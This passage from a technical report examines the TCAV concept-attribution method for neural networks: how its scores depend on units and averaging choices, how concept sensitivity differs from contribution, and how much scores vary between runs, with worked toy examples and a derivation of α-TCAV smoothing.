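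The size of the sensitivities also depends on the length of the CAV. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity with a CAV of length 1, but Captum uses the classifier's weights as they are. If a support vector machine perfectly separates the concept examples from the random ones, the gap between the two sets has width 2/|w|, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. A concept with a wider gap therefore has a shorter vector and, other things being equal, smaller sensitivities.

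Magnitudes also depend on whether the program differentiates the logit, the probability or the loss. According to the PyTorch Concepts library's documentation page *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the official TCAV code differentiates the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the class. The slope of this loss contains the factor 1 − p, so an input with p = 0.5 can weigh 50 times as much in a mean as one with p = 0.99, whereas a count weights them equally.

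Even with the units settled, a few large values can dominate a mean. Suppose concept C has a sensitivity of −0.1 on 99 inputs and +50 on one. A small step towards C lowers the logit for 99 of the 100 inputs, but the mean sensitivity is (50 − 9.9)/100 = 0.401, which suggests that C raises it. The TCAV score of 0.01 describes the class far better here. Strong effects in opposite directions can also average to zero, as in the first row of the table above.

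These are good reasons to distrust a bare mean, but not all of them justify discarding magnitudes. The rescaling argument mainly rules out comparisons between layers or networks. Within one layer, multiplying all the activations by 10 shrinks the sensitivities to A and B equally, so the 300-fold difference between them remains. It is still unclear how much of each concept a step of length 1 represents. For example, the average striped picture might lie 10 units from the average random picture, and the average dotted picture only half a unit.

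An analyst can supply the missing scale by using the difference of means as the CAV without normalizing it. The sensitivity is then the slope of the logit, with the typical gap between concept and random examples as the unit. Rescaling the layer no longer changes the result, because multiplying the activations by ten makes the CAV ten times as long and the gradient a tenth as large. The missing scale is therefore a reason to choose a unit and state it. The better argument for counting only signs is that it protects against outliers.

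### Summaries that use magnitudes

Kim and colleagues allowed for a measure based on magnitudes, and others have since proposed several. In the table, n is the number of inputs, and the sums and averages run over the class.

| Summary | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | share of inputs with S > 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Mean | ΣS / n | 0.01 | 2.996 | 0.401 |
| Positive share | sum of positive S / Σ\|S\| | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.835 |
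| Mean of tanh | Σ tanh(S) / n | 0.010 | 0.596 | −0.089 |
| Mean over spread | mean of S / standard deviation of S | undefined | 1.22 | 0.08 |

**The mean** is the only one of the five that keeps the full size of the effect. It requires a common unit for the CAVs and a check for outliers and cancellation.

**The positive share** is the formula in Captum's documentation for its "magnitude" score. Any common factor cancels, so the share needs no unit, but it also does not measure the size of an effect, and A scores slightly higher than B. The published source code computes the plain mean instead. For the five inputs in the earlier hand calculation, the documented formula gives 0.65 and the code gives 0.28. The sample output in the documentation shows magnitude scores of 0.6613 and 0.3387 for a pair of opposed concepts. These add up to 1, as positive shares for two opposite CAVs do, whereas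 means would add up to 0.

**The tanh function** squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, leaving small numbers almost unchanged and sending large ones close to the ends. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, used it to adapt TCAV to language models that rate restaurant reviews. They wanted to compare TCAV with the actual change in a model's output after someone edited a review, which required a number for each review and each rating. A count over the class could not supply one, so they passed the raw sensitivity through tanh instead. They used tanh because the sensitivities came from logits, while the changes they wanted to predict were differences between probabilities.

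Tanh gives the right range, but it does not convert a slope into a change in probability. A sensitivity of 1 becomes 0.76 whether the current probability is 0.5 or 0.99, although in the second case the probability can rise by at most 0.01. The result also depends on units. In the table, averaging the tanh values gives B a much higher score than A. If every sensitivity were 100 times as large, A would score 0.76 and B 0.30, because averaging the tanh values would be almost the same as counting signs. Schnoor and colleagues' α-TCAV, which smooths the threshold at zero, requires a choice of scale for the same reason.

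**The ratio of mean to spread** comes from Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*. They studied a network that classifies small patches of breast lymph node tissue as tumour or non-tumour. Their concepts were continuous measurements, such as the area of the cell nuclei or the contrast of their texture. In place of a classifier, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations to each measurement and used the weights as the concept's direction. Their score is

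Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

R² is the fraction of the variation in the measurement that the fit explains. Each Br is then divided by the largest absolute Br among the concepts tested, so the scores lie between −1 and 1.

On 300 patches, texture contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Texture correlation, which measures how closely neighbouring pixels follow each other, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. Their TCAV scores are 0.25 and 0.4 away from the neutral score of 0.5, but their Br scores differ in magnitude by a factor of four.

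Graziani and colleagues introduced Br partly because TCAV leaves out magnitudes, but the ratio also leaves out the overall magnitude. Multiplying every sensitivity by 100 multiplies the mean and the standard deviation equally, so the ratio stays the same. If concept A's sensitivities alternated between 0.009 and 0.011, its ratio would be 10, against 1.22 for B. The ratio depends on consistency, much as the count does. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, the TCAV score is a fixed function of the ratio, and scores of 0.75 and 0.1 correspond to ratios of 0.67 and −1.28. Most of the remaining fourfold difference would then have to come from R², which measures how well the network encodes the concept, not how the output responds to it.

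When the head is affine, S on logits is the same for every input, so its standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined. Graziani and colleagues differentiated the tumour probability instead, which multiplies this constant by p(1 − p) at each input. The constant's size then cancels, so every concept has the same ratio apart from its sign, and only R² would distinguish one concept's strength from another's.

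The factor R² is useful because it lowers the score of a poorly fitted concept. For the Euler coefficient, which describes the holes in a shape, the fit was unstable and explained almost nothing on average, so Br was close to zero, while a t-test on the TCAV scores gave a p-value of 0.01. But an analyst can get the same protection by reporting R² separately from the measure of sensitivity. The final division also causes problems, because the top concept always gets 1 or −1, even if the network barely responds to any of the concepts, and adding a new concept can change all the other scores.

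### What to report beside the count

No single number in the table can replace the others, so the most useful addition is the distribution of S(x), shown as a histogram or a set of percentiles. This takes almost no extra work, because the analyst has already computed every value to count the signs.

Where space allows only a few numbers, the mean can be split into four parts:

mean of S = (share positive × average positive size) − (share negative × average negative size)

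For concept B, this is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.01. The first share is the TCAV score. The four numbers distinguish all the cases of 0.5 and 0 described above, including zero gradients, where the shares add up to less than 1. They would not reveal one huge value among many small positive ones, so the percentiles are still useful. Extreme values are also worth examining because, as Graziani and colleagues suggest, they can point to difficult inputs or to mismatches in the data, such as slides from hospitals that use different stains.

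A histogram also needs a baseline. Schrouff and colleagues plot the sensitivities next to those from CAVs trained on shuffled labels, which shows roughly how large sensitivities to meaningless directions are. The histogram's width cannot replace this comparison because, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, variation across inputs does not measure uncertainty about the CAV.

Finally, the report should state the layer, the length of the CAV and the output that the program differentiated, since all three affect the magnitudes. If the CAV is an unscaled difference of means and the output is the logit, readers can compare the sensitivities with the margin by which the class usually wins. Suppose the zebra logit is typically 8 above its nearest rival and the sensitivities to a concept all lie between 0.01 and 0.05. The TCAV score is 1.0, but if the slopes stay constant between the two means, moving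 from a typical random picture to a typical concept picture would raise the zebra logit by less than 1% of that margin.

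## Being sensitive to a concept and using it

Suppose the histogram for stripes shows large positive sensitivities for every zebra picture. These sensitivities describe what would happen if each picture had slightly more of the stripes direction, so we can't conclude from them that the network recognizes zebras by the stripes already there.

### Four claims about a concept

Descriptions of TCAV often run together four claims:

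| Claim | What it means for stripes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the concept | The activations differ between striped pictures and others | A linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures |
| The concept is present | This picture shows stripes | Looking at the picture |
| The logit is sensitive to the concept | A small step along the CAV would change the zebra logit | The concept sensitivity S(x) |
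| The prediction rests on the concept | Without its stripes, this picture would have a lower zebra logit | Comparing the logit with and without the stripes |

The last claim is about the concept's contribution, which is the change in the logit when someone removes the concept from an input.

Encoding is the easiest to distinguish from the rest, because the classifier's accuracy does not depend on the head. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining networks through interventions, notes that being able to read a concept from a network's activations does not guarantee that those activations play a causal role in its behaviour. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which removing a property from the activations often left the predictions unchanged.

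A network can also encode a concept without being noticeably sensitive to it. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined two networks that grade learners' spoken English. One is built on the language model BERT and receives only a transcript. The other is built on the speech model Whisper and also receives the audio. From the activations entering the Whisper grader's head, a linear classifier told women from men with a balanced accuracy of 85%, where chance is 50%. Yet the cosine similarity between the resulting CAV and the gradient of the grade averaged only −0.02. (The 85% may be too high, since it comes from the training set, where a classifier with 2,048 weights can fit many accidental patterns.)

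The comparison between the two graders is less secure because the layers compared differ in size. For speakers whose first language is Dutch, the average cosine was 0.04 at the same layer of the Whisper grader, which has 2,048 activations, and 0.48 at the last hidden layer of the BERT grader, which has 20. In a layer with n activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any fixed vector, which is 0.02 for the Whisper layer and 0.22 for the BERT layer. Both averages are about twice what a random direction would give, so the difference between them may not mean that only the BERT grader responds much to this concept.

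### The contribution of a concept

If the head is affine, with h(a) = w·a + b, the contribution has a simple formula. The analyst chooses reference activations a′ to stand for the absence of the concept, for instance the average of the random examples. If v has length 1, the difference a − a′ splits into a part along v, of size v·(a − a′), and a remainder at right angles to v. Removing the concept means taking away the part along v and keeping the remainder. The logit then falls by

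contribution = (w·v)(v·(a − a′))

The first factor is the concept sensitivity S. The second is how far the input exceeds the reference along the CAV. TCAV uses only the sign of the first factor, so the score does not depend on how much of the concept any input contains.

A class can have a TCAV score of 1.0 even if its images never show the concept. Suppose a model has two activations, s for stripes and m for a horse-shaped body, and its logit for "horse" is 0.5s + 3m. The small positive weight on stripes is plausible if striped things in the training pictures were more often animals than furniture. The CAV for stripes is (1, 0). For 100 pictures of plain brown horses, the sensitivity S is 0.5 in every picture, so the score is 1.0. But the contribution of stripes, measured against a reference picture without stripes, is 0.5 × 0 = 0 in every picture, because the horses have no stripes.

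Some methods keep both factors. The integrated conceptual sensitivity of Schrouff and colleagues multiplies the distance from the reference along v by the average slope over that distance. When the head is affine, this reduces to the formula above. *TraNCE* (2025), which presents another concept-based method for explaining image networks, multiplies a classifier's weight by the concept's activation and interprets the product as the influence of the concept's presence or absence.

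The contribution depends on the reference, and changing the reference can reverse the contribution's sign. If the zebra logit has a weight of 2 on stripes and a picture of a zebra has s = 0.6, the stripes contribute 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 relative to a picture with no stripes. Relative to an average zebra picture with s = 0.8, they contribute 2 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.4, because this zebra has fewer stripes than average.

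Schrouff and colleagues tried several references. One subtracts a fixed amount of v from the input's own activations. Their measure then equals the exact difference between the outputs for the input and the reference, whatever the shape of the head. Another moves the activations to the classifier's boundary between having the concept and lacking it. A brown horse lies on the side without stripes, so this move adds stripes. The contribution is then negative, meaning that the lack of stripes lowers the horse logit.

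Removing a concept from a real picture is also difficult because other concepts may change with it. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) therefore add an explicit model of how concepts cause one another. For one photograph that a classifier had judged to show a young person, they computed the probability that it would have judged the person old if they had been old. This probability was 0.121 when the causal model let age affect grey hair and glasses, and 0 when it treated the concepts as independent. A step along a CAV uses no such model. The features that change together depend on which examples the analyst used to compute the vector.

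### Redundant cues

When the head is nonlinear, removing one concept at a time can miss concepts that the network depends on. Suppose that the zebra logit is min(s + m, 1), where s is 1 if stripes are visible and m is 1 if an upright mane is visible. A picture with both has a logit of 1. Removing the stripes leaves it at 1, and so does removing the mane, but removing both lowers it to 0. Each cue has a contribution of 0 on its own, although together they account for the entire logit. (The sensitivities are also 0, because the output has saturated.)

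Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit between the cues by averaging each cue's effect over all the orders of removal. Removing the stripes causes no drop if they are removed first and the full drop of 1 if they are removed second, so they get 0.5, as does the mane. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a method called ConceptSHAP that applies Shapley values to concepts.

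Two cues can also be redundant for the final answer but not for the logit. Suppose the zebra logit is s + m, and the network answers "zebra" whenever the logit exceeds 0.5. Each cue then has a sensitivity of 1 and a contribution of 1, but the network still answers "zebra" if either one is removed. Whether the prediction relies on the stripes therefore depends on whether "prediction" means the logit or the final answer.

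### Steps that no input could cause

A step along the CAV changes the activations directly, and there may be no picture that produces the new activations. For example, activations are never negative in a layer that ends with a ReLU. If an activation is 0 for some picture and the CAV's entry for it is negative, even the smallest step makes the activation negative, which no picture can do. The head's response to such values was never tested in training.

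A concept can score 1.0 even when the logit is the same for every input. Some networks rescale a layer's activations to a fixed length. Suppose a layer has two activations and rescales them to length 1, and the logit is a₁² + a₂². The logit is then 1 for every input. Let the concept examples lie at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and the random examples at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The difference of means points along the first activation, so the unit vector v is (1, 0). The gradient is (2a₁, 2a₂), so the derivative along v is S = 2a₁. If a₁ is positive for every input in the class, the score is 1.0. The derivative correctly describes how the head responds to a small step along v, but that step changes the length of the activations, and the earlier layers only produce activations of length 1.

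### Directions that overlap

In practice, the CAV often points partly in the direction of features other than the concept, a possibility this report has left out so far. Even a small component in those directions is enough to determine the score.

Consider a network that detects whether a bar is vertical. One activation measures the bar's orientation and another its colour, and the logit depends on orientation only, so w = (1, 0). An ideal CAV for the colour red would be (0, 1), with a sensitivity of exactly 0. Suppose that the analyst's CAV is v = (0.1, 0.995) instead, which is less than six degrees off. Then

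S = w·v = 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.995 = 0.1

for every input, and the TCAV score is 1.0. If the CAV leaned equally far the other way, S would be −0.1 and the score 0. Either score would suggest a perfectly consistent effect of colour in a network that ignores colour. Schrouff and colleagues found significant scores for colour in a trained network of this kind.

A lean of this size can arise without any serious mistake. If 55% of the red examples and 45% of the green ones are vertical, the difference of means is (0.1, 1), which gives the CAV above after rescaling. With 50 pictures in each set, drawn from a source where half of all bars are vertical, the difference between the two percentages has a standard deviation of 10 points, so chance often produces a gap this large.

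The contribution formula has the same weakness, because multiplying by the amount of the concept cannot correct a direction that partly represents something else. Changing a bar from green to red changes the activations by (0, 1) and does not change the logit, but the formula gives 0.1 × 0.995, or about 0.1.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) gives a philosophical version of this problem, arguing that a set of examples does not fully determine a concept's meaning, which makes methods such as TCAV unreliable. The red examples above fit the concept "red", but they fit "red and slightly more often vertical" even better.

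A linear classifier can also lean towards features unrelated to the concept because they help it separate the examples. Suppose the first activation, a₁, is the concept plus noise, and the second, a₂, is the same noise alone. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ recovers the concept exactly, so a good classifier has a CAV along (1, −1). If the logit is −a₂, the sensitivity is positive for every input, even though adding the concept would change only a₁ and leave the logit the same. *Navigating Neural Space* shows this effect in a two-dimensional network that is insensitive to a concept by construction. Rotating the noise direction changed the sensitivity along the classifier's CAV, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero. The difference of means does not fully solve the problem, though, since it produced the lean towards vertical bars in the earlier example.

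Some concepts overlap because they occur together in the world. Rane and colleagues cite beards and neckties in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where both appear almost only on men and their CAVs point in nearly the same direction. If two CAVs coincide, the contribution formula attributes the whole effect to each concept.

One remedy is to consider several concepts at once. Gupta and Narayanan describe a method called Interpretable Concept Basis, which writes the weights of the last layer as a weighted sum of concept directions. In the example with the bars, the directions are (1, 0) for orientation and (0.1, 0.995) for colour. The only weighted sum that equals w = (1, 0) correctly gives orientation a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0. The remedy works only if the list includes the concept that the network uses. If the analyst had listed only colour, the best fit would have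 given it a weight of 0.1.

Rane and colleagues also analyze concepts jointly, after finding that CAVs gave high scores to an artifact that was absent from the network's training data. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the others, and how much none of them explains. A large unexplained part can be a sign that something is missing from the list of concepts. But a concept can contribute to predictions without explaining any variation. If every input in the test set showed the same amount of stripes, stripes would explain none of the variation, even if every prediction depended on them.

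### Which inputs to count

The TCAV score also depends on which inputs the analyst takes the fraction over, and researchers choose them differently. Kim and colleagues use all inputs with the class's label. In their tests, Schrouff and colleagues use only those that the network classifies correctly, to separate the network's errors from the explanation method's. *Navigating Neural Space* defines the score over inputs that contain the concept, and Abraham and colleagues describe it as a count over the whole test set, regardless of class.

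These choices can give very different scores for the same network and CAV. Suppose that the zebra logit rises with the first few stripes and falls slightly once there are many, and that 100 zebra pictures divide as follows:

| Zebra pictures | Number | Positive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes visible, classified correctly | 60 | 15 |
| Stripes visible, misclassified | 10 | 5 |
| Stripes hidden, classified correctly | 10 | 10 |
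| Stripes hidden, misclassified | 20 | 20 |

The score is 50/100 = 0.5 over all the pictures, 25/70 = 0.36 over the correctly classified ones, and 20/70 = 0.29 over those with visible stripes. Over the pictures with hidden stripes it is 1.0. (With an affine head, the choice would make no difference.)

If the network needs stripes to recognize a zebra and the analyst counts only correctly classified pictures, most of those pictures will show plenty of stripes, and their logits may already have levelled off. The analyst will have discarded the pictures where a few more stripes would help most.

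The causal literature offers a way to choose inputs that fit the question. Bjøru and colleagues base their explanations on the probability of sufficiency, which is how often adding the concept would produce the prediction in inputs that lack both. For stripes, this means adding them to stripeless pictures that the network does not classify as zebras. The probability of necessity is how often removing the concept would remove the prediction in inputs that have both. In the example of the stripes and the mane, either cue is sufficient on its own, but neither is necessary.

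TCAV tests neither sufficiency nor necessity. Its inputs usually come from the class, and the network already classifies most of them correctly, so they are the wrong inputs for testing sufficiency. They would suit a test of necessity, but that test would need a step away from the concept, and TCAV takes a step towards it.

### Does the derivative measure use?

Many descriptions of TCAV imply that a network that is sensitive to a concept uses it. Schnoor and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes a concept, and that the sensitivities show whether the concept is "being used" for the prediction. Labroo and colleagues also distinguish encoding a concept from its influence on the prediction. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), which examines how an attacker could manipulate the scores, introduces the derivative as a measure of the concept's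 contribution. According to Gupta and Narayanan, the sign of S(x) shows whether the concept "had an effect" on the input. The example of a class of brown horses shows that this is wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues explain the derivative as the result of moving "a tiny bit" towards the concept, but then conclude that the score shows whether the concept's presence is important for the class.

This view has some basis because the derivative, unlike the classifier's accuracy, depends on the head. If moving along the CAV's direction never changed the head's output, S would be zero, so a clearly nonzero S shows that the head responds to that direction. To conclude that the network used the concept, an analyst must also assume that the direction represents only the concept, that the input contains the concept, and that the effect of a small step towards the concept predicts the effect of removing it.

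Critics such as Schrouff and colleagues reject the inference from being sensitive to a concept to using it. Rane and colleagues go further and group CAVs with linear classifiers, as methods that test only whether a concept can be read from a layer. This understates what TCAV measures, since two heads can give opposite scores for the same CAV. Their stronger argument is that a CAV computed for one concept at a time also picks up the effects of correlated concepts.

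In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) holds that part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Freiesleben is criticizing the belief that single units represent concepts, but his definition also covers combinations of units, so it can apply to a CAV. The classifier's accuracy is evidence about the first condition. The derivative is only weak evidence about the second, because it measures the effect of an infinitesimal change along the direction, not the effect of removing it.

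Sometimes an analyst wants to know the effect of slightly more of a concept. In a fairness audit, for instance, a speaking grader should not raise a candidate's grade for sounding slightly more Dutch, however Dutch the candidate already sounds. This applies even if most candidates don't sound Dutch, or if sounding Dutch contributed little to past grades. The auditor still has to rule out overlapping directions. In the training data of Labroo and colleagues, Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 6, so the CAV for "Dutch" may partly be a direction for speaking well.

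Developers who want a network to stop responding to a concept also need the derivative. *Navigating Neural Space* describes a method that retrains the network with a penalty on the square of S. The derivative is less suited to predicting how a skin cancer classifier will react when photographs start to include rulers. A ruler appears all at once, so a full-sized step, like the one Pfau and colleagues use, is closer to the real change.

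An analyst who wants to explain a past decision needs the concept's contribution instead. If a patient asks whether the ruler in a photograph led to the diagnosis of melanoma, the analyst would compare the classifier's output for that photograph with its output for the same photograph without the ruler. The same comparison could help a hospital decide whether the classifier will work there if the hospital does not use rulers.

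## Statistical theory of how much the score varies between runs

Two analysts can apply TCAV to the same network, with the same striped pictures and zebra pictures, and still report different scores, because each draws different random pictures to train the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which could lead to contradictory conclusions about the concept.

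### How a new draw changes the score

In the example worked by hand at the start, the network's logit is 3a₁ − a₂². The CAV is the concept average (1.6, 1.8) minus the random average (1.0, 1.0), which gives (0.6, 0.8), and the score over five inputs is 0.6. If a new draw of random examples has the average (1.1, 0.9), the CAV becomes (0.5, 0.9) and the score falls to 0.4. If the average is instead (0.9, 1.1), the CAV becomes (0.7, 0.7) and the score rises to 0.8.

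Shifts of 0.1 are common. If the two activations vary independently among random examples, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 50 examples has a standard deviation of 0.14 in each activation. The table gives the chance that each input has a positive sensitivity when the analyst draws N random examples. It includes one extra input, at a₂ = 1.125, where the sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) is zero.

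| a₂ | S along (0.6, 0.8) | N = 50 | N = 500 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1.125 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Using more random examples makes the sign consistent between runs at a₂ = 1 and a₂ = 1.25, but at a₂ = 1.125 the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however many examples the analyst collects.

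Fitting the classifier can also add some randomness. Wenkmann and Garreau found that changing the starting point of the fit had almost no effect for a small network trained on tabular data, so the random examples caused most of the variation there. Aslam and colleagues tested several larger networks, with 30 CAVs per concept, and attribute much of the variation to the choice of classifier. For a ResNet-50 on skin images, the average standard deviation of the score was 0.268 with support vector machines and 0.111 with a method equivalent to the difference of means. For a text classifier, the corresponding averages were 0.162 and 0.000. A support vector machine depends mainly on the few examples nearest its boundary, whereas a mean depends on all of them.

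### How fast the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau proved in 2026 how the CAV behaves as the number of random examples grows. They hold the n concept examples fixed and let the number N of random examples go to infinity. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Writing v_N for the CAV from N random examples and v_∞ for its limit, the theorem states that

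√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

For large N, then, the CAVs from repeated draws form a bell-shaped cloud around v_∞. The matrix Σ fixes the shape of the cloud, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the average concept example, so that in every direction from it a fixed share of them lie at least a fixed distance away.
- The classifier's constant term b falls as the random examples come to outnumber the concept examples, in such a way that N·exp(b) approaches a finite number.
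- The CAV converges to a single vector v_∞.
- Extreme activations are rare enough among the random examples, as they are if the activations are bounded or normally distributed.

The theorem gives the speed and shape of the CAV's convergence, but it assumes that the CAV converges rather than proving it. Wenkmann and Garreau call this their central assumption, and they checked all four of their assumptions empirically.

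The proof also gives an equation for v_∞. If each random example is given a weight proportional to exp(v_∞·a), where a is its list of activations, then the weighted average of the random examples equals the concept average minus (λ/n)v_∞, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The concept examples enter this equation only through their average and their number. With enough random examples, the logistic regression direction therefore does not depend on how the striped pictures differ from one another, and neither does the difference of means. The two limits can still point in different directions, because the logistic regression limit also depends on how the random activations vary.

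The theorem implies that the variance of the CAV falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, if one more technical condition rules out rare, extreme CAVs. For the difference of means, this result needs no limit theorem, because the concept average is fixed and the variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N.

The variance of the concept sensitivity S(x) also decreases as 1/N. For a given input, S(x) is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient z, so its variance is approximately z·Σz/N. At any given N, the variance is larger for inputs whose gradients are larger or lie along directions where the CAV is noisier.

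To test these predictions, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each N they trained 50 CAVs, each on its own random examples drawn from a pool of 1,000 (for images) to 50,000 (for text), and measured the variance among them. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The tests covered four kinds of data:

- Photographs, with texture concepts such as stripes
- Census records, with "male" and "female" as concepts for a network that predicts income
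- Film reviews, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives
- Pairs of images and text, using the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5

They report that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N throughout. Their own fitted curves suggest that this holds much better for some methods than for others. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that more random examples do not remove. For one layer of ResNet-50, the curves give these variances:

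| Method | N = 10 | N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.735 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 0.789 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

If the direction's variance fell as 1/N, going from 10 to 300 random examples would reduce it 30-fold. With support vector machines, the default in the original code, it barely fell. The theorem describes what happens as N goes to infinity, so it does not strictly conflict with these curves, but an analyst with 300 random examples should not count on the 1/N rate.

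### Why the score may not settle

In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the score's variance fell at first and then levelled off, although one would expect it to keep falling as the CAV stabilizes. They attribute this to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is zero or close to it. Such an input keeps switching between counting towards the score and not counting, as the one at a₂ = 1.125 does in the table above.

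They present this as an intuition, and it needs qualifying. An input flips indefinitely only if its sensitivity along v_∞ is exactly zero while its gradient is not. If the gradient is zero, S is zero in every run and the input never counts. An input with a small but nonzero sensitivity eventually stops flipping. In the toy network, the input at a₂ = 1.25 has a sensitivity of −0.2, and its standard deviation falls to 0.2 only at about 380 random examples. That is more than the largest N in the experiments, so a variance that looks flat up to 300 might well fall later.

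Flips also tend to happen together, because every input in a run shares one CAV. Suppose 10% of the class is borderline and these inputs all have similar gradients. The score then jumps between two values 0.1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and adding more class pictures of the same kind does not reduce this spread. With an affine head, the whole class flips at once, so a concept with no real effect scores 0 in about half of the runs and 1 in the rest.

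The size of the remaining variation differs greatly between settings. With logistic regression, the fitted curves imply a standard deviation of about 0.04 at N = 300 for one layer of ResNet-50, but 0.15 for one layer of the film-review classifier. Using the difference of means instead lowers the figure for that film-review layer to 0.04, with a fitted floor of practically zero. For the concept "male" in the census data, support vector machines give 0.32.

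Borderline inputs alone don't easily explain why the levelling-off depends so much on the method. They could explain some of the difference, because each method has its own limiting direction and so its own borderline inputs. But where the CAV itself stops improving, as it did with support vector machines, the sensitivities keep changing too, and even those well away from zero can continue to change sign.

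### Averaging several runs

The usual remedy is multi-run TCAV, which averages the scores from s CAVs, each trained on a separate subset of the random examples. From the beginning, Kim and colleagues recommended repeated runs, typically 500, to test whether the scores were consistent. If the runs are independent and each score has variance V, the average has variance V/s. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.5/√s, or about 0.09 for 30 runs and 0.02 for 500.

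Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the decline by dividing 2,000 random pictures into different numbers of subsets. With a fixed supply, more runs mean fewer pictures in each, so 500 runs would leave only four per run. Schnoor and colleagues point out that smaller subsets give noisier CAVs, which can make the individual scores more variable.

Smaller subsets also change what the average estimates. In the toy network, the input at a₂ = 1 has a positive sensitivity along the long-run CAV, but with 50 random examples it counts as positive in only 65% of runs, so it contributes about 0.65 to the multi-run score, even after a million such runs. For any single input, noise in the CAV moves the average towards 0.5. Across a class, the shifts for inputs above and below 0.5 can partly cancel.

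Repeated runs leave out another source of variation, because they normally reuse the same concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples. The covariance of a difference of means is then

C₁/n₁ + C₂/n₂

where C₁ and C₂ describe the spread of the random and concept activations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. Suppose the two spreads are equal and the analyst has 50 pictures of each kind. Even an unlimited supply of random pictures would only halve the variance. The other half comes from the choice of 50 striped pictures, and comparing runs that share those pictures cannot reveal it.

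Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples. Larger sets generally made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, but their effect on the score was less regular. Rane and colleagues note that concept scores can shift substantially when the concept's examples change slightly.

### Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve

α-TCAV, the gradual count that Schnoor and colleagues propose, replaces the jump from 0 to 1 at zero sensitivity with a smooth curve. Each input contributes

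Φ(αS(x))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. The number α sets the steepness. As α goes to zero every input contributes 0.5, and as α goes to infinity the ordinary count returns.

To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity S of a single input as normally distributed across different samples of N examples, with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The mean μ is the sensitivity without sampling noise, and σ measures how much noise each example contributes. An input is neutral if μ = 0. This model agrees with the normality theorem for a fixed input and large N.

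If an analyst added a normal error with mean zero and variance 1/α² to S and counted the input whenever the result was positive, the input would count with probability Φ(αS), which is the value of the smooth curve. Smoothing therefore gives the average result of this noisy count without drawing any noise.

This interpretation leads directly to the value of α that reproduces multi-run TCAV. A CAV from one of s equal subsets gives a sensitivity with variance sσ²/N, while a CAV from all the examples gives σ²/N. The extra noise has variance (s − 1)σ²/N. Setting 1/α² equal to this gives

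α* = √(N/(s − 1)) / σ

With this steepness, the smoothed score has the same mean as multi-run TCAV with s runs, but it requires only one CAV.

The other special value makes the score a probability. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the analyst regards every value of μ as equally plausible. After observing S, the analyst's distribution for μ is normal with mean S and variance σ²/N, so the probability that μ is positive is Φ(√N S/σ). This is the smoothed score with

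α† = √N / σ

Schnoor and colleagues call this the calibrated choice. With five subsets, α* is half of α†, so the curve that imitates multi-run TCAV is flatter.

### Variances for a neutral input and a clear one

The model gives exact variances for a single input. The table compares the methods for five subsets. For the clear input, μ is three times the standard deviation of the noise in a CAV computed from all the data.

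| Contribution of one input | Neutral: mean | Neutral: variance | Clear: mean | Clear: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count, one CAV | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.0013 |
| Multi-run TCAV, five CAVs | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.910 | 0.0164 |
| Smoothed with α*, one CAV | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.910 | 0.0062 |
| Smoothed with α†, one CAV | 0.5 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 0.983 | 0.0024 |

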